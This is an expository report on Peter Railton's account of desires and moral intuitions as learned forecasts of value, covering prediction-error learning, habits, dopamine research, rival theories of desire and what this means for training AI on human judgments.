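# Moral learning as the prediction of value, and what it implies for teaching values to AI

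## How a learner comes to predict value

Moral learning is how people come to tell right from wrong, partly through teaching and partly through experience of how actions turn out. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what people acquire through it. The philosopher Peter Railton has done the most to develop one answer, which this report calls the forecast account. It holds that a desire or a moral intuition is a learned prediction of how good or bad something will be, and that experience corrects this prediction much as it corrects a person's guess about the weight of a suitcase.

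Companies that build AI systems train them partly on people's ratings, comparisons and verdicts. If moral judgments are learned predictions of value, good ones are worth copying, but a machine that learns from people who had too little evidence, or learned from the wrong signal, will also learn their mistakes. Whether machines should learn their values from these judgments therefore depends largely on how people learn to predict value and where that learning goes wrong.

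An intuition, as the term is used here, is an assessment that a person makes without deliberation and often cannot explain. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, compares it to a native speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical. The speaker judges immediately and may be unable to say why, but the judgment relies on a great deal of stored information about the language. A desire is a state that draws someone toward an outcome or an action. Intuitions and desires both come in degrees and can turn out to be misplaced, so it is at least natural to try comparing them with forecasts.

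### Learning from error

Learning theory, a field that psychology, neuroscience and computer science share, gives the idea of a correctable forecast an exact form. The reward is the signal that trains the learner. It may be food, pain or praise, or in a computer simply a number. The value estimate is the learner's current prediction of the reward that will follow from a situation or an action. The prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. After each experience the learner moves its estimate part of the way toward the reward it got:

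V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the value estimate, r is the reward, and r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error the learner corrects in each update. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old V.

Suppose someone tries a new café with no expectations, so V starts at 0. Each lunch is worth 10 on some scale of enjoyment, and α is 0.2. The first lunch produces an error of 10, so the estimate rises by a fifth of that, to 2. The second lunch is less surprising, with an error of 8, so the estimate rises by only 1.6. After five lunches the estimate is 6.72. Then the cook leaves, and every lunch after that is worth −5.

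| Lunch | Reward | Estimate before | Prediction error | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 4.88 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.88 | 5.12 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.90 | 4.10 | 6.72 |
| 6 | −5 | 6.72 | −11.72 | 4.38 |
| 7 | −5 | 4.38 | −9.38 | 2.50 |
| 8 | −5 | 2.50 | −7.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 | −5 | 1.00 | −6.00 | −0.20 |

The estimate stays positive through three bad lunches and turns negative on the fourth. A customer who went by the estimate alone, and who could otherwise have a lunch worth 0 at home, would eat all four before giving up. With a learning rate of 0.5, the customer would give up after two, but their estimate would also swing sharply after every unlucky lunch at a good café. A high rate works better when the world changes often, and a low one when single outcomes are a poor guide.

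The customer does not need to remember any particular lunch, because the estimate is already a running average that gives the most weight to recent lunches. With α at 0.2, the latest lunch counts for 20 percent, the one before it for 16 percent, the one before that for 12.8 percent, and so on. In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2013) points out another advantage of learning only from errors. When one cue already predicts a reward reliably, the reward produces no error, so the learner gives no credit to other cues that happen to be present.

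Learning this way also has a weakness when a forecast leads the learner to avoid something. Once the estimate turns negative, the customer stops going and has no new lunches to learn from. Even if the old cook came back, the estimate would stay at −0.20 indefinitely. Only an occasional lunch despite the forecast, or a report from someone who still eats there, would correct it.

### How one forecast trains another

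The reward at the café is immediate, but many actions are rewarded only at the end of a long series of steps, and the rule as it stands credits only the last step. Temporal-difference learning addresses this by treating arrival in a promising situation as if it were itself a reward.

In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, the psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) explains the method with a rat in a maze. The rat happens to turn right out of a red room and finds cheese. The next time it is in the red room, it feels an urge to turn right, although it has no representation of what lies beyond the door. Reaching the red room is now rewarding in itself. If the rat gets there by turning left out of a blue room, the left turn comes to feel good too, and the blue room also becomes worth reaching. In this way, the rat acquires a chain of urges that leads it through the maze to the cheese.

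The change to the update rule is small. For the left turn out of the blue room it reads:

V(blue) ← V(blue) + α(r + V(red) − V(blue))

V(red) is the estimate for the right turn out of the red room, and r is 0 because there is no food between the two rooms. (Learning theorists usually shrink the later estimate slightly, so that distant rewards count for less.) If α is again 0.2 and the cheese is worth 10, the blue estimate stays at 0 on the first run through both rooms, because the red estimate is still 0 when the rat enters the red room. The cheese then raises the red estimate to 2. On the second run the blue estimate rises to 0.4 and the red to 3.6, and on the third they reach 1.04 and 4.88. Value spreads backward from the cheese, so the estimate for the earlier step always lags behind the estimate for the later one.

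The rat never gets cheese immediately after turning left. It corrects its forecast for the blue room against its later forecast for the red room, so any mistake in the red-room forecast passes back to the blue-room one. In a long chain, the learner corrects only its last forecast against the reward itself and the rest against other forecasts.

Recordings from the brains of monkeys fit this pattern closely. In experiments that Cushman reviews, researchers gave macaques juice after a visual cue and measured the firing of midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation. At first the neurons fired when the juice came. Once the cue predicted the juice perfectly, they stopped firing at the juice and fired at the cue, as they should if they carry a prediction error and the cue has gained value of its own. In later experiments the response moved back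 again, to an earlier cue that predicted the original one. Brain imaging in people shows comparable signals for juice and money, and also for social rewards such as facial expressions or other people's approval of a gift to charity. The findings on social rewards connect the theory to morality, because if a smile or a frown can train people as juice does, they receive training signals throughout their ordinary life with others.

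### Habits and maps

Greene's rat is what computer scientists call a model-free learner. It attaches a value directly to an action in a situation, without representing the action's consequences. This is a cached value, meaning one that is stored so that it doesn't have to be computed again. A model-based learner builds a model of causes and effects and uses it to predict an action's consequences and, from them, the action's value.

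Using a cached value takes almost no effort, while the effort of searching a map grows rapidly with the number of choices. Cushman gives the example of a person who can reason out the better of two mortgages, which differ in a few numbers, but can hardly do the same for two houses, which differ in many connected ways. Each step in a long calculation is also another chance to make a mistake. But a map makes it easier to adapt to change. If a passage is blocked or the cheese is moved, a rat with a map can plan a new route as soon as it knows, while a rat with cached values has to learn again by trial and error, with its old habits still leading it the wrong way.

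Experimenters distinguish model-based from model-free behavior by devaluation. They keep a rat hungry and train it to press a lever for food. They then take it out, feed it until it loses interest in food, and put it straight back. A rat that uses a model should leave the lever alone, because it predicts that pressing will bring food it doesn't want. Rats do this under some conditions, but under others they go back to pressing. The model-free explanation is that these rats press without expecting food, because pressing still has the highest cached value of any action in that box and feeding them did not change that value.

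Whether a rat keeps pressing a lever for food that has made it ill depends partly on how long it has trained. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams let some rats make 100 rewarded presses and others 500, then gave them a drug that made them ill after eating the pellets. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered anything, so the rats could learn nothing new from pressing it. The lightly trained rats pressed much less than before, while the heavily trained ones pressed about as vigorously as rats whose pellets had never made them sick.

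Railton gives a household example. He always flips the light switch at the top of his cellar stairs, and his reward has always been a view of the steps. One day the bulb burns out, and on his way to the cellar to replace it, he flips the switch anyway. His model of the situation includes the dead bulb and the spares in the cupboard, which is enough to predict that the switch won't work. But the cached value of flipping the switch operates alongside the model, and reaching the top of the stairs triggers it. Experience does eventually change the cached value. Railton remarks that if he could find no new bulb for several weeks, repeated disappointment would wear the habit away, and he might start reaching for a flashlight instead.

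The habit in the cellar story is familiar, but experimenters have had trouble producing one like it in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that volunteers with three days of training kept pressing a key for a snack they had already eaten their fill of, while volunteers with one day of training pressed less. Three later studies failed to find the difference. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of the people who seemed to be acting from habit still wanted the snack. They used money instead of food, and devalued one of the outcomes by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habitual pressing than one day did. Most students adjusted to the change, and those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about it. *Investigating habits in humans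 with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no effect of longer training on people's sensitivity to devaluation, and noted that even the animal result does not always replicate.

None of this shows that people lack habits. When experimenters force volunteers to answer very fast, habitual responses appear, and the same volunteers respond correctly when they have longer to prepare. Experiments may miss habits because deliberate control usually overrides them before people respond, or because strong habits take months to form and a three-day experiment is too short.

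A different doubt concerns the update rule itself. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people who had to learn which of three keys went with each of several pictures. Someone who stores a learned value for each choice should become less likely to press a wrong key the more often it has proved wrong. People behaved that way when they had few pictures to learn, but in four of the five datasets that included sets of six pictures, past mistakes had no visible influence at that size on which of the two wrong keys a person pressed. The model that fitted best combined a quick but limited working memory with a slow process that strengthens whatever response the person makes, right or wrong. Together they can look just like value learning, because memory steers the person toward good responses and repetition then strengthens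 them. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, people choosing among four options seemed to replace the old estimate for the chosen option with the latest reward, which amounts to a learning rate of 1.

If Collins is right about such tasks, a strong pull toward an action may reflect how often someone has done it, and only indirectly how well it turned out. That would be a problem for the forecast account, since a record of repetition predicts nothing about value. But the tasks consist of key presses with instant feedback, which differ greatly from years of dealing with other people, and Collins accepts that other designs might reveal value learning that these tasks hide. The doubt also applies most to theories that treat moral intuitions as cached values. Railton relies more on models of cause and effect, which can produce a quick intuition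 just as a map can give an immediate sense of direction.

### Reward and value

In learning theory, the "value" of a situation usually means the total reward a learner can expect from it. Moral philosophers use the word for what is in fact good. Here, "value" on its own has the philosophers' meaning, and "value estimate" means the learner's prediction of reward. The update rule contains no term for what is good and only adjusts the value estimate to match the reward, so the learner never finds out about anything the reward leaves out. Cushman describes the reward function as "a subjective mapping of events onto internal hedonic states". Reward therefore depends on how events feel to the creature, which need not match what benefits it.

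Greene illustrates this with two rats. The first eats food that makes it sick a few hours later. If it already eats the food out of habit, it may need several bouts of nausea to learn to avoid it, but it does learn, because nausea is a signal that produces a prediction error. The second rat's favourite food contains a poison that it cannot detect and that builds up slowly until it kills. The rat's estimate of the food's value settles on the reward it gets from the taste, and its prediction error shrinks to zero. By the standard of the update rule it has learned perfectly, and more meals of the same kind will not teach it that the food is harmful.

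A model-based rat would also eat the poisoned food if its model contained nothing about the poison. Still, Greene thinks this rat would be easier to save. If it understood English, we could tell it what the food will do, and it could add that to its model. The warning would mean nothing to a purely model-free rat, so we would have to lace the food with something nauseating. People can heed such a warning, and often do, even though the food may still look delicious.

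Greene concludes that good learned intuitions need both good data and a good trainer. Good data are cases representative of those the learner will later face. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean is fairly well prepared for the Mediterranean but poorly prepared for a frozen lake in Manitoba. A good trainer is any source of feedback, human or not, that rewards what is really worth having. A fishing instructor, for example, must know which fish are worth catching. The café customer had a good trainer but went wrong because the earlier lunches no longer represented the later ones. The poisoned rat went wrong even though its world never changed, because its trainer was faulty from the first meal.

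A machine's reward can be wrong for two reasons. First, the smiles, frowns and consequences that trained people's judgments may differ from what is good. Second, the machine learns from those judgments, often through a reward model, a program that predicts which of several outputs people will prefer, and its predictions may differ from the judgments. Even a reward model that predicts people's judgments accurately does not correct errors in what trained those judgments.

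### Switch and Footbridge

Much of the argument about moral intuitions concerns two imagined cases based on the work of the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers on the track. A bystander can push a lever to send it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one worker instead. In Footbridge, the same trolley threatens the same five workers, and the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track beside a very large man. The bystander is too light to stop the trolley, but pushing the man off the bridge would stop it, killing him and saving the five.

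Most people say that the bystander should push the lever in Switch but should not push the man in Footbridge, though either act would kill one person and save five. This pattern holds across a wide range of cultures. Greene notes that few people can coherently justify treating the cases differently. Both verdicts are therefore intuitions in the sense defined above.

The cases are unusual for a theory of learned prediction because the reader is told the outcomes in advance. In life, someone who shoves a stranger off a bridge can hardly know that five people will live because of it, and in people's experience violent shoving nearly always ends badly. The reader has to set that aside and take the five rescues as certain. People who considered only the stated outcomes would judge both cases the same way. Most people don't, and researchers disagree about whether a cached value, an unspoken rule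 or a sound reading of the situation leads them to reject the push.

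## Desires as learned forecasts of value

A person who acts on a desire usually finds out what getting its object is like. Desire is therefore an easier test of the forecast account than a verdict on an imagined trolley case, which has no outcome to experience. On one common philosophical view, however, the person has nothing to find out, because wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about. Someone who wants water is disposed to go wherever they believe water is, and the wanting consists of nothing more. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, calls this the action theory and quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get".

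The philosopher Warren Quinn argued against the action theory with an imaginary case. Radioman turns on any radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. He has only the disposition to turn them on. By the action theory, that is enough for him to want them on, but it seems wrong to say that he wants anything here. The entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Dennis Stampe. A tennis player who believes that a certain way of serving will cause a double fault may, through nerves, become disposed to serve that way without wanting to double-fault.

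The action theory also makes it hard to see how anyone could learn what to want. A belief that doesn't match the world is false, and the believer should change it. A thirsty person's desire to be drinking water doesn't match the world either, but nobody calls it false. The remedy is to find water, after which the desire fades. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Decision theorists rely on it too, since they usually let evidence correct degrees of belief but take basic preferences as given.

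### Railton's definition

Railton accepts that Radioman has no desire. He discussed the case in an address to the American Philosophical Association, *That Obscure Object: Desire*, which appeared in 2012. According to the page-by-page notes in *Railton, Peter* (2013), he argued there that a bare disposition leaves out the attraction a person feels toward what they want, and that the results of acting feed back into this attraction. He gave the idea a full definition in his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017). If p stands for some state of affairs, such as being a partner in a law firm, a desire that p consists of:

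1. a degree of favourable feeling toward p,
2. which produces and regulates "a degree of expectation that p will be satisfying or beneficial", along with a matching degree of motivation to pursue p,
3. and which tends to grow stronger or weaker as later experience meets, exceeds or disappoints that expectation.

The favourable feeling plays roughly the role of the value estimate in learning theory, and the gap between expected and actual satisfaction plays the role of the prediction error. Radioman does not meet the first condition of the definition, because he has no favourable feeling about radios and expects nothing from them.

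Railton's main example is a law graduate who gets her dream job at a leading New York firm and makes partner well ahead of schedule, then concludes, "I've learned that this isn't the life I want after all". By the action theory, her desire has been a complete success. On Railton's account, her favourable feeling about being a partner led her to expect a satisfying life and kept her working toward it. The life fell short of that expectation, and as the disappointments continue, the feeling weakens and so does her motivation. Conversely, someone who dreads a thing and finds it better than expected will dread it less, and may even come to want it.

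Learning this way is slow, since the lawyer gets her best evidence only after years of work. She can also learn the wrong lesson because, as Railton notes, people often can't tell what is disappointing them. If she blamed New York, she might stop liking the city but still want the job.

Railton defines belief in the same way, with confidence in place of favourable feeling. For example, his watch is sometimes unreliable in the tropics, so he trusts it less there and looks for confirmation before an important meeting. He takes the parallel from David Hume, whom others usually cite for a sharp division between belief and desire. Hume argued that believing something must involve more than adding another idea to the thought of it, because people can combine ideas as they please but cannot choose what they believe. Railton extends this argument to desire. Combining the idea of eating gravel with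 the idea of goodness creates no expectation of benefit and no urge to eat gravel. So the favourable feeling is not a judgment that p is good, and a person can have it without making that judgment.

A desire on this definition can have both directions of fit because it has several parts. The motivation is directed at changing the world, while the favourable feeling can be mistaken, because it can be out of proportion to what p is worth. Hume thought such mistakes were common, and that people often choose a nearby pleasure over a distant good even when they are fully convinced that the distant one is better.

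Railton's account also requires desires to be more than drives to relieve a bodily lack, because hunger as a mere drive makes no forecast that could be wrong. He points to dogs that still wanted to eat when experimenters kept their stomachs full through a tube. The dogs didn't lack food, so he concludes that they wanted to eat because their brains assigned a positive value to eating. A desire can even arise without prior experience. An advertisement that shows a watch on attractive, confident people may make a viewer expect something good from owning it, and buying it is then the first real test of that expectation.

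### Expected and received reward

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder also connect desire with learning, but they don't treat desire as a forecast. In their reward theory, to want something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. They give the example of Juan, a beginning dancer who steps backward in sync with his partner and gets a smile. If the smile produces a positive learning signal in Juan's brain, which makes him more likely to step that way again, then he wants the smile or something it signifies, such as his partner's approval.

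Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the brain's reward system but thinks they have picked the wrong state. The system tracks both current reward and the reward it predicts will come next. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with a state that tracks current reward, whereas Pober holds that to desire p is for the reward system to predict that p will be rewarding.

Two of Pober's examples show how the two theories differ. Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought of them disgusting. She tries some to avoid offending her host, loves them, and orders them from then on. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later he buys one and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. According to the original reward theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the Milky Way, because only the frog legs turned out to be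 rewarding. According to the revised theory, Marge began to want frog legs after her first bite, and Homer wanted the Milky Way until he tasted it.

The revised verdicts are more natural, but Arpaly and Schroeder can explain the cases too. Perhaps Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Perhaps Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would still provide it. Pober admits this is possible and bases his argument mainly on timing. A desire has to move someone to act before they get what they want. The response to received reward comes too late for that, because it starts only once they have it, while the response to expected reward can begin as soon as a cue appears.

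The timing argument is persuasive about the state that sets off a particular action, but less conclusive about the lasting desires that people have even while asleep, which Arpaly and Schroeder set out to explain. Pober assumes that a momentary desire is a lasting one that has become active. Someone could reply that the lasting desire trains the forecasts, and the forecasts then set off the action.

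Arpaly and Schroeder keep predictions out of desire because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a person can both believe and desire that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, and that the content is the same in both cases. The belief and the desire differ in how the person should respond if the morning is grey. They should give up the belief, but if they had a weather machine, they should act on the desire and make it sunny. A desire can therefore contain a prediction without being a belief.

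The forecast account needs something like Pober's version. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, what people want for its own sake is the standard for judging their forecasts. The disappointed lawyer would then be learning which jobs meet a standard she already had.

### Means and ends

Railton recognizes that defenders of the usual view would say the lawyer always wanted a satisfying life and wrongly believed that a partnership would give her one. On their account, what she learned changed only her beliefs, not her basic desire.

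*Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell's response to an earlier paper by Railton, puts the problem more generally. Suppose someone wants to try an exotic fruit because they expect a new and pleasant taste. They seem to want the taste, and the fruit only as a means to it. But if they want the fruit for its own sake and expect nothing further from it, they have no expectation that experience could disappoint, so Railton's definition doesn't apply.

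Chappell also suggests a solution, which is that a desire can exist because of an expectation without being a desire for the thing expected. Someone who keeps getting brain-freeze from ice cream may come to dislike ice cream itself, and the dislike may persist after they learn to eat it without pain. They no longer believe that ice cream will hurt, so the dislike can't be a conclusion from that belief. Similarly, a person may want the fruit for its own sake even though the desire would fade if the fruit kept disappointing them. Chappell's best guess is that people's ultimate desires regulate one another in this way.

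Temporal-difference learning shows how such a desire could form, since the rat in the maze comes to find the red room rewarding without representing the cheese beyond it. Hume's remark about nearby pleasures supports the same reply, because someone who correctly believes that one good is greater than another may still have to bring their desires into line with that belief. But Chappell describes the link between expectation and desire as possibly a "brute (non-rational) psychological mechanism". If disappointment merely causes the desire to fade, it is unclear why the change should count as learning.

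### Wanting without liking

People with an addiction may crave a drug intensely long after it has stopped giving them any pleasure. If a desire is a forecast of satisfaction that experience corrects, repeated disappointment should weaken the craving until it disappears. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain why it persists by distinguishing liking from wanting. Liking is the pleasure a person takes in an experience or in the thought of it. Wanting, in their technical sense, is a pull toward something, which they call incentive salience. The two normally occur together, but in addiction wanting can persist without liking.

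Railton uses the same evidence to support his account. If liking and wanting can separate, then desire has parts, as his definition requires, and in a healthy desire the liking governs the wanting. According to notes on his 2012 address, he argued that addictive drugs act directly on the wanting system and so bypass correction by liking. The abstract of a later talk, UMBC's *Desire and Addiction* (2017), describes addiction as "a regulative failure internal to desire". The craving therefore doesn't refute the account, which describes how desire works when this regulation succeeds.

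Railton has independent grounds for calling drug cravings a malfunction, because drugs act on the brain chemistry involved in wanting. He would need other evidence to say the same of a stubborn desire that no drug sustains. In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers gives a further reason to separate the urge to act from the evaluation of an option. In his view, people weigh their options by how good or bad each one seems, and the urge affects the decision only indirectly, for example because resisting it takes effort and is unpleasant.

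Arpaly and Schroeder argue that an addicted person deserves less blame than someone equally driven by desire alone. On their interpretation of the brain evidence, drugs cause the reward system to predict more reward than the drugs deliver. Since they identify desire with the treatment of received reward, in their view the extra push toward the drug comes from a faulty prediction and goes beyond what the addicted person intrinsically wants. They also think that people deserve praise or blame only for what comes from their intrinsic desires. On Pober's theory the inflated prediction *is* the desire, so this excuse fails, although he thinks that other excuses probably succeed.

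Railton takes a position between theirs, that the craving is part of a desire but favourable feeling no longer controls it. This seems the best description of someone who sincerely says that they no longer enjoy the drug and can't stop pursuing it. Pober's description fits better while the person still expects to enjoy the next dose and is wrong every time.

### Change and learning

*On Desire 2018. Part 53* (2018), a blog post about Railton's chapter, accepts his description of how desires change but denies that the changes amount to learning what things are really worth. Someone who gets a rash from a poisonous plant may come to dislike running through bushes of any kind, and someone who is sick after eating one bad mushroom may pick every mushroom out of their food for years. Experience caused both aversions, but most bushes and mushrooms are harmless.

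Railton counts a new desire as learned only when it comes from responding to relevant evidence and corresponds to a genuine value. This is because nobody can learn something that isn't so. If he texts a friend that he is back in town, and he is mistaken, the friend has good reason to believe it but hasn't learned it. By this standard the fear of mushrooms is a mistake, and more varied experience would tend to correct it. Railton grants that this correction is only probable, because any limited run of experience may be unrepresentative and the learner may lack the categories needed to notice what matters. A person who can't tell one mushroom from another can't learn which ones to avoid. Someone who has stopped eating mushrooms, like the café customer, gets no new evidence.

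Even unlimited and perfectly representative experience may not be enough. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) examines learners who react more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones, or the reverse, as its authors say brains are known to do. Suppose that an activity is worth 10 half the time and 0 the other half, and that the learner's rate of correction is twice as high for a bad surprise as for a good one. The estimate V settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

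10 − V = 2V

This gives a V of about 3.3, although the average reward is 5. A learner with the opposite bias settles at about 6.7. (Statisticians call these values expectiles.) Two people could have the same experiences for a lifetime and end up with one wanting the activity much more than the other, and neither would get any signal that something was wrong. The lower figure might be sensible caution or pessimism, depending on how much a disappointment really matters, which the update rule doesn't determine.

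Railton's best reply is that belief is in a similar position. Philosophers no longer expect anyone to start from beliefs beyond doubt, and call people rational if they respond well to new evidence from wherever they start. He proposes the same for desire. This is a good defence of revising desires in the light of experience, but belief still has an advantage, because the fact a belief is about can refute it, as when someone expects a stone to fall and it floats. The lawyer's dissatisfaction tests her desire almost as directly, because she wanted a life that she would find satisfying. Someone who wants their great-grandchildren to flourish never gets such a test. Railton says that he has mostly considered cases in which people can experience what the thing they want is really like. He thinks people can learn about more abstract desires if they can detect, even indirectly, a gap between what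 they imagined and what they brought about. He follows Hume in treating sympathy as one source of such feedback, because it lets people feel the suffering of others.

### What dopamine signals

The best-known biological evidence for learned value estimates comes from dopamine neurons, whose firing in monkeys closely resembles a prediction error. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that the resemblance is misleading. They proposed that an animal learns mainly by searching its memory for what came before an important event, such as the arrival of food, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth finding.

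Suppose that a tone is always followed by sugar water, but that half of all the sugar water arrives without a tone. Looking forward, the tone predicts sugar 100 percent of the time. Looking backward, only 50 percent of the deliveries had a tone before them. An animal that stores the backward figure can still work out the forward one with Bayes' rule, provided it also knows how common tones and deliveries are:

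P(sugar | tone) = P(tone | sugar) × P(sugar) / P(tone)

Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region where many researchers expected to find prediction errors. In one test, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals prediction error, the first drops should produce the largest response, because they're the most surprising. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse, although the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, the mice learned that a sound predicted sugar, and then the sugar stopped. The dopamine response to the sound persisted well after the mice had stopped licking in anticipation. When the researchers kept the sugar after each sound but added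 extra, unannounced drops, the response to the sound faded faster than it had when the sugar stopped. That fits a backward-looking learner, for whom every unannounced drop is evidence that the sound doesn't cause the sugar.

Later experiments have not settled the matter. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened a learned association more when they came without warning than when another cue preceded them, and took this as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, published in January 2026, defends the retrospective account by proposing that animals may treat two cues that precede the same reward as alike, so that a reward following the other cue still supports the general link between cues and rewards. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, from February 2026, compared the growth of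 the dopamine response to a cue with that of the dip when an expected reward fails to come. The response to the cue emerged after about 25 trials without the reward, and the dip only after about 107. In standard prediction-error models, the two develop together or the dip comes first. The researchers acknowledge that a model in which animals learn the timing of a reward later than the association might also fit.

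Other researchers keep the idea of prediction error but change what is predicted. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), Costa, Shimbo and colleagues presented rats with pairs of neutral cues and no reward. Dopamine still responded, and the responses shrank as the pairs became familiar. Novelty alone could explain the shrinking, but the researchers attribute the overall pattern to prediction errors in general. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025), dopamine in another part of the striatum fitted a reward prediction error based on only some of the information the animal had.

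Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Artificially stimulating dopamine neurons also makes rats learn about a cue they would otherwise ignore as redundant, which shows that the signals matter for behavior. But only 55 to 80 percent of the neurons in the original monkey experiments showed the pattern. Researchers can explain some of the exceptions by adjusting the standard model, but Dudhabhate and Costa think that others, such as dopamine's role in learning without any reward, cannot be reconciled with it. They expect the field either to improve the model greatly or to abandon it.

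Railton's account depends relatively little on the dopamine findings. He cites them as support, but his definition of desire requires only that favourable feelings produce expectations and change when those expectations fail. A backward-looking learner also forms forecasts and revises them as evidence comes in. His account would be undermined only if the forecasts did not respond to outcomes.

Arpaly, Schroeder and Pober have more at stake, because they identify desires with states of a reward system that learns from prediction errors. Pober knows of the work by Jeong and colleagues and leaves open which parts of the brain carry out the computation, but he considers the error model safe. That is too confident, because Jeong and colleagues offer a different account of how animals learn about rewards. His verdicts on Marge and Homer would hold even if the error model were wrong, because both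 depend only on what people expect before they taste. The argument about blame is much less secure, because it assumes that drugs, by flooding the brain with dopamine, inflate the reward a person expects. If dopamine signals something other than prediction errors, Arpaly and Schroeder lose their evidence that a false prediction drives the craving, and Pober loses his reason for calling the craving a desire.

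## Moral intuitions as learned forecasts

The lawyer who made partner could compare the life she expected with the one she got, but someone who thinks an action is wrong never sees or feels its wrongness in that way. If moral intuitions are forecasts too, Railton has to explain what they predict and how experience could show that they are mistaken. He thinks they draw on a person's learned model of people and situations, including how an action would affect those involved and what sort of person would do it. He takes the outline of this view from David Hume, who thought that people form moral beliefs in much the same way as they form beliefs about cause and effect.

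### Hume's model

People experience only particular, passing events, but they form general beliefs. After a few burns, a child believes that hot stoves burn, including stoves the child will never touch. That general belief doesn't follow logically from the few burns. Earlier philosophers often appealed to innate ideas to explain how people form such beliefs. Railton argues that this doesn't help, because an innate idea can be wrong, and even a correct innate rule doesn't specify when to apply it. If people needed a second rule for that, they would need a third to apply the second, and so on without end.

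Hume's solution was that people project the patterns they have met onto new cases without waiting for proof, and experience then corrects their expectations. Forming expectations this early is useful because someone who expected nothing could never be surprised. In Hume's phrase, the first impulse of a belief is "broke into pieces" in proportion to its successes and failures. Someone whose first three letters to an office got quick replies will expect a quick reply to the fourth. If half of the later letters get no reply, the expectation weakens to match.

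Morality also requires an interest in other people. Hume explained this by sympathy, which involves simulating what it is like to be someone else or one's future self. Imagined suffering has some of the force of real suffering, so it affects how people feel about whatever causes it. Without having to start with moral principles, they come to approve of actions and traits that tend to benefit people in general, and to disapprove of those that tend to harm them, even when they have nothing to gain or lose themselves.

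### Six criteria

Because Railton holds that nobody can learn something that isn't so, his theory seems to need a list of moral truths before it can begin, and philosophers don't agree on one. Railton avoids this problem by comparing morality with science. Scientists with rival theories still agree on much of what makes an argument scientific, and he thinks that people with rival moral theories share a moral point of view in the same sense. He describes it with six criteria:

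1. Impartiality: the judgment does not depend on the judge's own interests or group.
2. Generality: its grounds extend beyond the case at hand.
3. Consistency: like cases get like treatment.
4. Independence of authority: nobody's say-so is enough to justify it.
5. Guidance of thought and action: it makes a difference to what the person thinks and does.
6. Non-instrumental concern with harm and benefit: what happens to those affected matters in itself, and not only as a means to something else.

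Science shares the first five. But harm is a reason in its own right in morality, and it isn't in science. A chemist may care whether a compound is poisonous to people, but the harm it does is not a reason to believe one theory of its structure over another.

The sixth criterion is deliberately weaker than the view of some utilitarians that impartial concern with harm and benefit is the whole basis of morality. Theories based on duty also usually include duties to avoid harming people and to help those in need, and theories based on virtue count generosity as a virtue. Railton can therefore ask whether a child has begun to learn morality without first deciding which theory is true, much as a historian can ask when people began to do science without deciding between rival theories in physics.

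Some views fail the test. Someone who thinks actions are wrong simply because God forbids them, for example, rejects the fourth criterion. Railton argues against this view in the Future of Life Institute's interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), saying that a being could be supremely powerful and know everything and still be malevolent. Its commands would have moral force only if it were also good, so its goodness can't come from its commands.

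A judgment can meet all six criteria and still be wrong. Two people may be impartial, consistent and concerned about harm, but still disagree about whether to push the man in Footbridge. If the question has a right answer, at most one of them has learned it. A learner who meets the criteria has begun to think morally, but Railton needs other evidence that the learner's thinking is accurate.

### From trust to a felt verdict

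In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), Railton suggests that moral learning could start from two simple dispositions, curiosity and default trust. Infants notice patterns, form expectations, and find it uncomfortable when these fail, even when nothing they want is at stake. They respond by paying closer attention rather than by expecting less. Infants also have to trust their senses before they can learn where those senses mislead them. An infant can't first check that its eyes are reliable, because any check would use its eyes, or other senses and a memory that it hasn't checked either.

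The same is true of other people. An infant who refused to rely on any adult until that adult had proved reliable would never find out which adults were. An infant who trusts the wrong person can learn from the bad surprise, but one who distrusts the right person gets no surprise to learn from. The café customer who stopped going to lunch had the same problem. Railton compares default trust to cooperating on the first turn of a game, with no guarantee that the other player will do the same.

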